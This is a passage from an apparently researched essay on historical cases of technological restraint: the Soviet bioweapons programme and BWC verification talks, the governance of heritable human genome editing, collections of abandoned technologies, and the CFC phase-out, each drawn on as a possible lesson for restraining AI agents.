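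The programme relied heavily on factories that could start production when war threatened. Alibek said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year. In peacetime much of the factories' equipment stood idle, and it is hard to tell what an idle fermentation tank is for.

On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, in what Wampler calls the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible during the 1980s, but in 1992 he led a team there that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away,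 a pattern that infected meat could not have produced.

The accident did not slow the programme; the government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk. Sheep deaths in Utah had led to hearings, newspaper investigations and, indirectly, a presidential review, but in Sverdlovsk the secret police took away the victims' medical records, and no voter, journalist or legislator learned enough to object.

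Outsiders learned the size of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw large production equipment and a chamber for explosive tests. Their hosts said the work was defensive. The visitors left convinced it was offensive but could not prove it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He ordered an end to offensive work and agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits. The visits broke down in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Later Russian governments have denied that there was an offensive programme.

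### What the renunciation changed in other countries

Soviet leaders had several possible motives for cheating, and the evidence does not show which mattered most. Many assumed that the United States was cheating too. Wampler suggests that disclosures about American work, Rothschild's remarks and the vague boundary around defensive research all added to this suspicion. The Senate revealed the CIA's store only after the Soviet government had founded Biopreparat, so that disclosure can at most have helped to keep the programme going. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has claimed that double agents working for the United States fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, part of the American government was undermining the government's own renunciation of biological weapons.

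Other Soviet motives had nothing to do with suspicion. Soviet biologists told the leadership that genetic engineering would transform biological weapons, and they wanted money for a science the country had neglected. Some officials may also have seen American withdrawal as a chance to take the lead. Since the Soviet programme was decades old in 1969, it would probably have continued whatever Nixon did. His decision helped get the Soviet Union to sign a treaty but did not visibly restrain what its laboratories made.

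Whether Nixon's choice counts as restraint depends on how much he gave up. He gave up weapons that other competent officials wanted. The American Joint Chiefs saw some value in them, and the Soviet Union thought them worth the labour of tens of thousands of people, even though it too could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. In the race game, having that substitute made holding back the better choice for the United States whatever its rival did, which makes the sacrifice look smaller. Nixon would also hardly have made it if his own defence secretary had thought biological weapons essential.

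Countries without nuclear weapons offer a harder test of the norm against biological weapons, because they had no equally powerful substitute. A few broke the norm. Iraq made anthrax and botulinum weapons in the 1980s, when it had signed the convention but not ratified it, and South Africa ran a smaller secret programme as a full member. Most countries appear never to have tried. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports on the current negotiations, counts this as an underlying success and gives the convention a major share of the credit. The treaty probably helped by making such work shameful and illegal. But fear of nuclear retaliation and the difficulty of using the weapons effectively would have discouraged many of the same governments, and there is no comparison group of countries that lived without the treaty.

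### Failed and unfinished attempts at verification

From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have made countries declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The George W. Bush administration doubted that the visits could establish compliance, and worried that they would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Some scientists and arms control analysts disagreed with the rejection because they thought imperfect checks were better than none.

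The doubt about detection had some basis. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories and factories can grow bacteria in bulk and that two of them secretly work on weapons. Inspectors visit them all, and become suspicious at 90 per cent of the weapons sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. They will then report about

(0.90 × 2) + (0.05 × 998) = 1.8 + 49.9 ≈ 52 sites,

and more than 96 per cent of their suspicions will be false. If they wrongly suspected only one innocent site in a thousand, they would report about three sites and be right roughly two times out of three. But that requires a sign that innocent sites almost never show, such as filled bombs, and a programme that waits until wartime to fill them can avoid showing it.

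Inspection would still be useful despite this calculation. It would narrow the search from 1,000 sites to 52 suspicious ones, and inspectors could return to those, interview staff and compare records. Anyone cheating would also have to keep more people quiet and put up with more disruption. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines weapons by their intended use, and it shows that inspections can work under such a ban. It adds lists of dangerous chemicals and requires factories to declare how much they make. This kind of accounting is harder for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from one vial in a few days.

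Talks resumed after members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) describes this as a marked change of tone from a country that had long resisted verification, and notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel found no further American action by December. Specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but according to Fluegel none of them expects it to solve the problem alone. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the specialist blog The Trench, is less favorable to the proposal.

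Delegates had agreed about half of the working group's draft report by December 2025 (CBW Events, 2025), about 70 per cent by February 2026 (CBW Events, 2026), and 93.5 per cent by the end of the August 2026 session, including passages they had accepted only informally. These percentages overstate the progress, since the remaining text contains some of the hardest disputes and members can still reject the whole report. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, singles out disagreement over export controls on biological materials and equipment.

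Even full agreement on the text would not lead to inspections, because the passages on verification mostly concern what a further working group may discuss. In August, eleven months after Trump's speech, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in that part of the text. Delegates settled almost all the sub-paragraphs on the scope of those discussions by borrowing language from Article I. The last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the report before it reaches the convention's review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

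A ban on AI agents could face the same difficulty if it depended on what developers intend. Since chatbots and agents can share a language model, a company could describe almost any training as preparation for harmless use. Inspectors could check compliance more easily if the rule covered things that leave records, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks or a person's approval of each payment. Agents for sale are also easier to find than secret weapons, because a company has to tell customers what its product does. An agent that a company uses only inside its own laboratories would be harder to detect, because the evidence would be internal logs and staff testimony.

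## Case history: heritable human genome editing

Heritable human genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on. No country is known to permit it, and the only known births from edited embryos came from one Chinese scientist's experiment in 2018. Biologists had also agreed to hold back from a powerful genetic technique in 1974, but they resumed work within months.

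### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

The best-known editing tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which researchers first described in 2012. A guide molecule leads a protein to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the protein cuts. The cell then repairs the cut, often badly enough to disable the gene. Researchers can also supply a correct sequence for the cell to copy.

Doctors can edit the genes in a patient's body cells. To treat sickle cell disease, for example, they remove blood-forming cells, edit and test them in a laboratory, and return them to the patient. The patient's children do not inherit the edits. American regulators approved the first such therapy, Casgevy, in December 2023, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025).

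Mistakes are more serious in an embryo because they can affect the whole body and later generations. *Human germline gene editing needs global regulation* (2020) explains that an off-target edit, a cut in the wrong place, might cause cancer or a genetic disease. The other main hazard is mosaicism. If the tool is still working after the embryo begins to divide, some cells get the intended edit and others get a different edit or none.

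Mosaicism also makes embryos hard to test. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit, scattered at random, and a laboratory examines five of the embryo's cells, the chance of missing the edit is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Laboratories also usually take these cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, so the sample may not match the cells that become the child.

### The pause of 1974

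In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes, and she and Berg gave up the plan. Their laboratory held back alone, and two years later others overtook it when John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA in the same bacterium. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg's group lost the credit for being first, and that Stanford applied for a patent naming only Cohen and Boyer.

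The next pause came on 26 July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any harm and that some worthwhile work would suffer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied.

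The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of them agreed to resume the research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended stricter safeguards for experiments with higher estimated risk. It still advised against a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

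The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into detailed rules in July 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on leaving. For riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria, of which no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The NIH funded most of the research and could enforce its rules by withholding funding, but it could not enforce them on privately funded laboratories.

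Work expanded because experience suggested that the dangers were small and because companies saw that bacteria could make valuable drugs such as insulin. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH issued its rules. Competition soon made the rules harder to follow. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team continued for several weeks after discovering the breach but eventually destroyed the copies.

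The rules also changed how Genentech made insulin. Copying the natural human gene would have required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so the company hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which the rules did not restrict in the same way. Its scientists used that gene to produce insulin in September 1978. The NIH began to relax its rules later that year, partly because new findings suggested that bacteria could not easily read natural genes from higher organisms. The restriction had redirected work within a growing industry, towards a method that carried less of the feared risk and produced the same drug.

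Proposals to pause AI often cite the 1974 pause as a precedent, but it had unusual advantages. The field was small, one agency paid for most of the American work, and the scientists expected to resume after a meeting early the next year. The pause is therefore a better guide to starting to use a technology under rules than to giving one up.

### A line drawn before the tool existed

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the Asilomar meeting not to discuss the genetic engineering of humans, because the ethical arguments would distract from laboratory safety. The subject came up again in the early 1980s, when doctors wanted to try gene therapy on patients. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin published a letter, signed by more than 50 religious leaders and theologians, that opposed engineering human reproductive cells.

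The NIH advisory committee on recombinant DNA responded by separating the two uses. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021), three members of a working group drafted a paragraph on the subject during a lunch break on 1 April 1985. The published version said the committee would consider body-cell therapy but "will not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations". "Germ-line" refers to eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. Walters and colleagues, one of whom belonged to the working group, say the group wanted to create a safe haven for body-cell research. The paragraph remained in place, with small changes, until 2019.

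Other countries set similar limits. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, prohibits heritable changes and binds 29 countries. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, a 2014 paper, reports a survey of 14 countries that allowed work on human embryonic stem cells, 13 of which prohibited changes to the germ line. These governments gave up little, because nobody yet had a practical way to edit an embryo.

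CRISPR made embryo editing practical. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. At a summit in Washington that December, the organisers supported laboratory research but opposed any pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was wide agreement to go ahead. Since 2016 the US Congress has used the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the agency from acknowledging any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A survey of position statements, *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018), found that most expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being.

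### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, because the father was infected. According to *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), He Jiankui claimed the edit would make the girls resistant to the virus.

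The medical case was weak even if the editing worked. Clinics can already prevent a father from infecting his child with HIV by washing the sperm, and He Jiankui's team took this step. The twins did not receive the natural CCR5 variant known to protect people, and the data he presented suggested mosaicism.

Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui's experiment. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. Chinese rules from 2003 already barred clinics from altering embryos' genes for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a general law about unlicensed doctors.

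The announcement came just before a second international summit, in Hong Kong. The summit's organisers said the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a responsible route towards them. Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others disagreed with that emphasis. In March 2019 they published a call in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, but wanted laboratory research and body-cell therapies to continue.

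### How countries enforce the ban

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) has the most complete count of national policies. The researchers looked at 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. The table shows how they classified those 96, using figures from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a summary by one of the researchers.

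| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 0 | 11 |
| Prohibits outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No specific policy found | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 prohibit it. The count makes the prohibitions look more uniform than they are, because it includes guidelines and treaties as well as laws. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that guidelines carry no legal penalties, and that most of the laws predate gene editing and do not mention it. In *Response to Levrier re* (2021), Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn explain that they classified the policies by their wording and did not try to predict how courts would apply them.

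Most of these countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is easier to police than a ban based on purpose, like the one on biological weapons. Whatever its reason for editing embryos, a laboratory cannot produce a baby without a fertility clinic, a doctor and a woman willing to carry the child. Clinics need licences, and doctors who break the rules can lose theirs. In Britain, a clinic may place only certain kinds of embryo in a woman, which exclude edited ones.

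Funding limits are another barrier. China's main science foundation does not pay for heritable editing, and American law bars federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Private investors can replace this money, so funding bans are weaker now than the NIH's rules were in the 1970s. The block on FDA review is stronger because it applies regardless of who pays. It also covers more than Congress originally intended, according to Walters and colleagues. It prevents American clinics from using a donor's egg to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria (small structures with their own DNA), a treatment that Britain allows.

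Scientific journals have less power. *Nature* and *Science* rejected Huang's 2015 paper, but another journal published it, and *Nature* later named him one of the year's important scientists. A refusal to publish probably matters more to a researcher who wants recognition than to a company that wants customers.

He Jiankui got past several of these barriers. Chinese investigators said his team had forged an ethics approval, and no authority intervened before the birth. The authorities punished him only after the experiment. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Zou and colleagues report that he did not get the authorities' approval and has not gone ahead.

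### What the 2018 case changed

The norm against heritable editing was more than 30 years old when He Jiankui broke it. Even researchers who hoped to see heritable editing one day condemned him, which showed how widely scientists shared the norm. The case also showed that a determined scientist with access to a clinic could ignore it.

The clearest effect was in China, where the government amended its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting an edited embryo. The criminal penalty is up to seven years in prison. The number of articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in China's largest academic database also rose, from fewer than ten in 2015 to 205 in 2019, according to Zou and colleagues.

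Outside China, it is harder to find a lasting effect on the rules. Many of the prohibitions in the 2020 survey are older than the case, so the total of 75 doesn't measure its influence. Some institutions became more open to eventual use. A commission convened by American and British academies published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), which set out the conditions a country should meet before allowing any. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The World Health Organization issued a framework the same year and recommended a review after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no assessment had appeared by the end of 2025.

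The incident therefore strengthened an existing norm, mostly because the country where the violation took place turned a weak rule into a criminal law. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl harmed an industry that already had customers and working plants, whereas heritable editing had no established business for the scandal to shrink.

### What couples would gain

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease already have an alternative to editing. A clinic can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and transfer an unaffected one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, which causes disease even when the other copy is normal, about half of the couple's embryos will be unaffected. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, which causes disease only when a child inherits two, about three-quarters will be unaffected.

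Selection can still fail, because many healthy embryos do not lead to a birth. Suppose that a couple is at risk of passing on a dominant disease, and that each embryo the clinic transfers has a one-in-three chance of becoming a baby. Each embryo they create then has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six, of becoming an unaffected child. With five embryos, the chance of at least one such child is

1 − (5/6)⁵ = 60 per cent.

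The table compares this with two imagined kinds of editing, both of which do no harm.

| Method | Five embryos | Ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 60% | 84% |
| Selection, plus editing that corrects half of the affected embryos | 76% | 94% |
| Selection, plus editing that corrects all of them | 87% | 98% |

For couples who can have unaffected embryos, even perfect editing would help only about as much as another round of IVF that yielded five more embryos. That is a real benefit, since IVF is expensive and exhausting and some women produce few eggs. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who want to avoid passing on a condition that causes bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF they got one unaffected embryo, but Nicole miscarried. Selection cannot help a much smaller group of couples, whose embryos would all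 be affected, for example because both parents have the same recessive disease.

The other substitute, treating the child after birth, has received most of the money. By 2023 an American registry listed more than 80 trials using CRISPR on conditions such as cancer and sickle cell disease. Companies would probably have preferred body-cell therapies even without a ban. The patients are already ill and can often consent, and a trial can show results within a few years, whereas a company that edited embryos might have to follow the children for decades. But the 1985 distinction probably helped protect these therapies from opposition to engineered babies. They are still an imperfect substitute, since the organisers of a 2023 summit called their cost unsustainable and treatment after birth can't always undo damage that began in the womb.

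Heritable editing is a weak example of restraint under the test AI Impacts uses, which requires an actor to pass up substantial value, because its present benefit is small. Forgoing it would be a larger sacrifice if it became safe, and larger still if it could enhance healthy children. But nobody can yet reliably edit traits such as intelligence, because they depend on too many genes. AI agents already make money, so they are more like bacterial insulin in 1978 than edited embryos.

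### The start-ups

On 27 May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of safety evidence and ethical agreement, and the small number of cases where editing would be useful. The groups also have an interest, since many of their members work on body-cell therapies and another scandal over gene-edited babies could damage public trust in all gene editing. Their call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. They repeated it in November after reports that companies were trying to make heritable editing seem normal (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on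 Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups that had considered editing embryos to be used in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders. She then started Origin Genomics, which is "solely focused on research", according to its launch announcement.

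Origin works in New York with embryos donated by families with inherited diseases, including three from the Ezras, who have also invested in the company. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editing tools correct the harmful mutation. They are also trying to repair a breast cancer mutation in other kinds of cells. In September 2026 Tie showed NPR an editing tool entering those cells, which she called "the very first step". She hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. Congress would not have to pass a new law allowing this, because the restriction is a clause in the agency's annual funding bill and lapses if Congress leaves it out. But legislators have kept renewing it, and a member who wanted to remove it would have to defend editing babies during budget negotiations.

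Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article based on British and American press reports. The company reportedly considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to start pregnancies and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering trials.

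Tie says that hundreds of millions of people have the diseases she wants to prevent. Editing could help far fewer, because many of their parents did not know they were at risk, and most of those who did could have used embryo selection. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks the companies' real business is improving babies, which Tie denies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, worries that Origin is giving families false hope and that a mistake made in haste would set back the whole field.

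Newer tools are more accurate than the one He Jiankui used. Base editing, for example, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. But editing embryos remains difficult. In June 2026 ISCT highlighted a *Chemical & Engineering News* report that base editing in human embryos had fixed some mutations and created others.

By autumn 2026 the start-ups had private money and legal access to embryos, but neither Origin nor Preventive had announced a pregnancy. If they produce convincing safety data, the agreement between countries may not last. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that national policies will diverge once heritable editing is shown to be safe and effective. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines were already more encouraging in tone than those of other countries. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, fears that patients will travel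 to countries with looser rules. A single country that licensed clinics to edit embryos could treat couples from everywhere else, and other governments would have to decide whether to punish parents who came home with a healthy child.

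## Collections of cases, and the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons

A few case histories cannot show how often people halt a promising technology. AI Impacts and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas have each gathered a larger collection of cases with AI in mind.

### Three temptations

AI Impacts wanted to know when ethical concerns, or risks to other people, can outweigh large and concrete incentives. By 2023 its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied three technologies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these along with eleven plausible cases that the organization had not investigated, including airships and fracking.

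One case study covers geoengineering, here meaning spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Heninger attributes this to a shortage of research, which he traces to opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups. Until 2006 a taboo kept publication down to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Scientists planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place. Even so, in April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according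 to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*.

The estimated benefit of geoengineering, in the trillions of dollars, overstates any one country's incentive to try it, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the worldwide benefit. He also assumes that geoengineering is much less risky than unchecked climate change. A government that doubts this may be holding back to protect itself, and its restraint would then not meet AI Impacts' test.

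For nuclear power, Heninger estimated what the United States gives up by making reactors expensive. The study, also published as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), supposes that reactors could make electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal and could supply an extra fifth of the 4 billion megawatt-hours the country uses each year:

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

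The $20 figure depends partly on American builders matching South Korean construction costs, which nobody has independently audited. The saving also nearly disappears if the reactors replace natural gas instead of coal. Heninger also counts thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year from air pollution. Preventing these deaths is a stronger argument for reactors, but an electricity company earns nothing by doing so.

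Heninger's remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts (2023) calls this a technology that ethical concerns slowed rather than stopped, since review boards have approved dozens of such trials. Heninger estimated that challenge trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. He assumed the preparations could have been complete by July 2020, but his own figure for the fastest possible preparation is eight months. Preparations that began in January 2020 would have finished in September, and a two-month trial would then have ended in November, when the ordinary trials reported anyway.

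Rick Korzekwa, a colleague of Heninger's, drew lessons from the studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He concluded that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support the norms. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing among doctors, which might hurt it more than a fine. Scientists have the most influence early on, while a field is small and a few prestigious people set its limits. Regulators can withstand great pressure because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something good. Restricting the use of a technology also slows its improvement, because its makers get less experience building it.

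Korzekwa was least sure about who could have captured the value, and he could not tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He expected AI companies to capture more of the value they create than reactor builders or geoengineers could, which would make AI harder to resist. AI also already has a large research community, so a taboo among scientists may come too late. Restricting use might do little to slow dangerous AI if companies can develop it with little deployment.

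### A long list without a rate

Maas's list has about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. His Verfassungsblog essay separates delays from deliberate decisions to abandon a technology. Some delays happened because nobody noticed an easy improvement, such as the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after about five thousand years of weaving. Others came from government policy, such as the limits Japan's Tokugawa rulers put on firearms for 250 years. The abandoned projects include a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas's reasons include treaties, fear of accidents, cost and quarrels between officials, so only part of the list is restraint. He has said that many cases need much more analysis, and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was and how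 well it transfers to AI are subjective.

In a comment on the essay, Gietelink Oldenziel asked how many of the examples had really failed for technical, economic or military reasons. He focused on the early electric car. He pointed out that the energy a battery can store for its weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and he doubted that buyers' taste could have had an effect that large. Buyers' dislike of a car can also reduce investment in better batteries, but by that reasoning almost any failed product would count as a case of cultural resistance. A case belongs on a list of restraint only if there is some evidence, such as minutes or rival bids, that the technology would have been worth developing.

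Even a perfect list would not show how likely restraint is, because that also depends on how many comparable technologies went ahead. The table shows the share of technologies that people stopped, under invented assumptions about a list of 160.

| Comparable technologies that went ahead | All 160 are restraint | Half are commercial failures | Half are commercial failures, and the list contains only a fifth of the true cases |
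|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,440 | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| 15,840 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The last column allows for Maas's argument that abandoned projects leave few records. The missing records could matter a great deal, but the number of technologies that went ahead, which nobody has counted, matters more.

It is not obvious which technologies to count. Heninger concedes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most technologies face no ban or crushing regulation, but notes that most are not frightening either. A fair count would cover technologies that informed people at the time considered both valuable and dangerous, and a researcher would have to choose them without looking at what happened next. This is difficult because a ban can itself make people remember a technology as dangerous.

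The missing cases also make it hard to tell why technologies were stopped. Suppose people stopped ten out of 100 dangerous technologies, and scientists had campaigned against nine of the ten. If scientists also campaigned against 81 of the 90 that went ahead, their campaigns made no difference, because one technology in ten stopped with or without them. If they campaigned against only nine of the 90, half of the technologies they opposed stopped, compared with about one in 80 of the others. A list of stopped technologies would show campaigns against nine of the ten in both situations. Korzekwa's lessons about norms and scientists have this weakness, although the nuclear study partly avoids it by including France, which went ahead.

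Nuclear weapons are one of the few entries on Maas's list for which someone has counted the attempts. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes, but only ten countries have ever built a bomb, so roughly seven programmes in ten ended without one. Nuclear weapons still exist despite this high rate of abandonment, because restraint halts a technology only if every actor holds back. If five AI companies each had a 70 per cent chance of giving up agents, and decided independently, the chance that all five would give them up would be only 17 per cent. In practice each company would watch the others, which could make a joint halt more or less likely.

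### How industry gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are on AI Impacts' list of plausible cases. An American team developed them around 1930 to replace the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

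Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react again, and one atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs. Factories were making more than 800,000 tonnes of the two main kinds each year.

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and they were easy to do without. Butane and similar gases could propel the spray more cheaply, though they are flammable, and people could also buy roll-on deodorants. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1975 the household-products maker S. C. Johnson said it would remove CFCs from its cans. American regulators banned most CFC sprays from late 1978. The European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut in this use, although its manufacturers could have bought the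 same substitutes. Public backlash and regulation therefore probably explain much of the American change.

The ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or the cleaning of electronic parts. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had nearly returned to its 1974 level. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. It knew of chemicals that would work, but they would have cost several times as much, and customers had no reason to pay extra while a competitor could still sell them CFCs.

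In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The news of an "ozone hole" alarmed the public, although researchers did not yet agree on its cause. In September 1986 the main American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs, and DuPont soon called for such limits. They were influenced partly by the science, and partly by American producers' fear that their own government would act alone and leave the market to European rivals. A treaty would bind the Europeans as well and create customers for the expensive substitutes. DuPont could also afford to change, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

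Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten extra years to comply. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them.

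An invented example shows why the trade measures became stronger as countries joined. Suppose a country saves 30 a year by continuing to use CFCs, and makes a yearly profit of 2 from selling refrigerators and cars to each of the other countries. If ten countries have joined, staying out costs it 20 in lost trade, so it stays out. Once 16 have joined, staying out costs 32, so it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. The rule about two-thirds of consumption meant that the trade measures started with a large group of members. In the race game, a rival that keeps building takes the market of those who stop, but the protocol closed most of that market to countries that kept using CFCs.

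Halving consumption was not enough, because CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and just keeping them from accumulating required a cut of about four-fifths. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone had thinned over the populated northern latitudes too, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. Two years later they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

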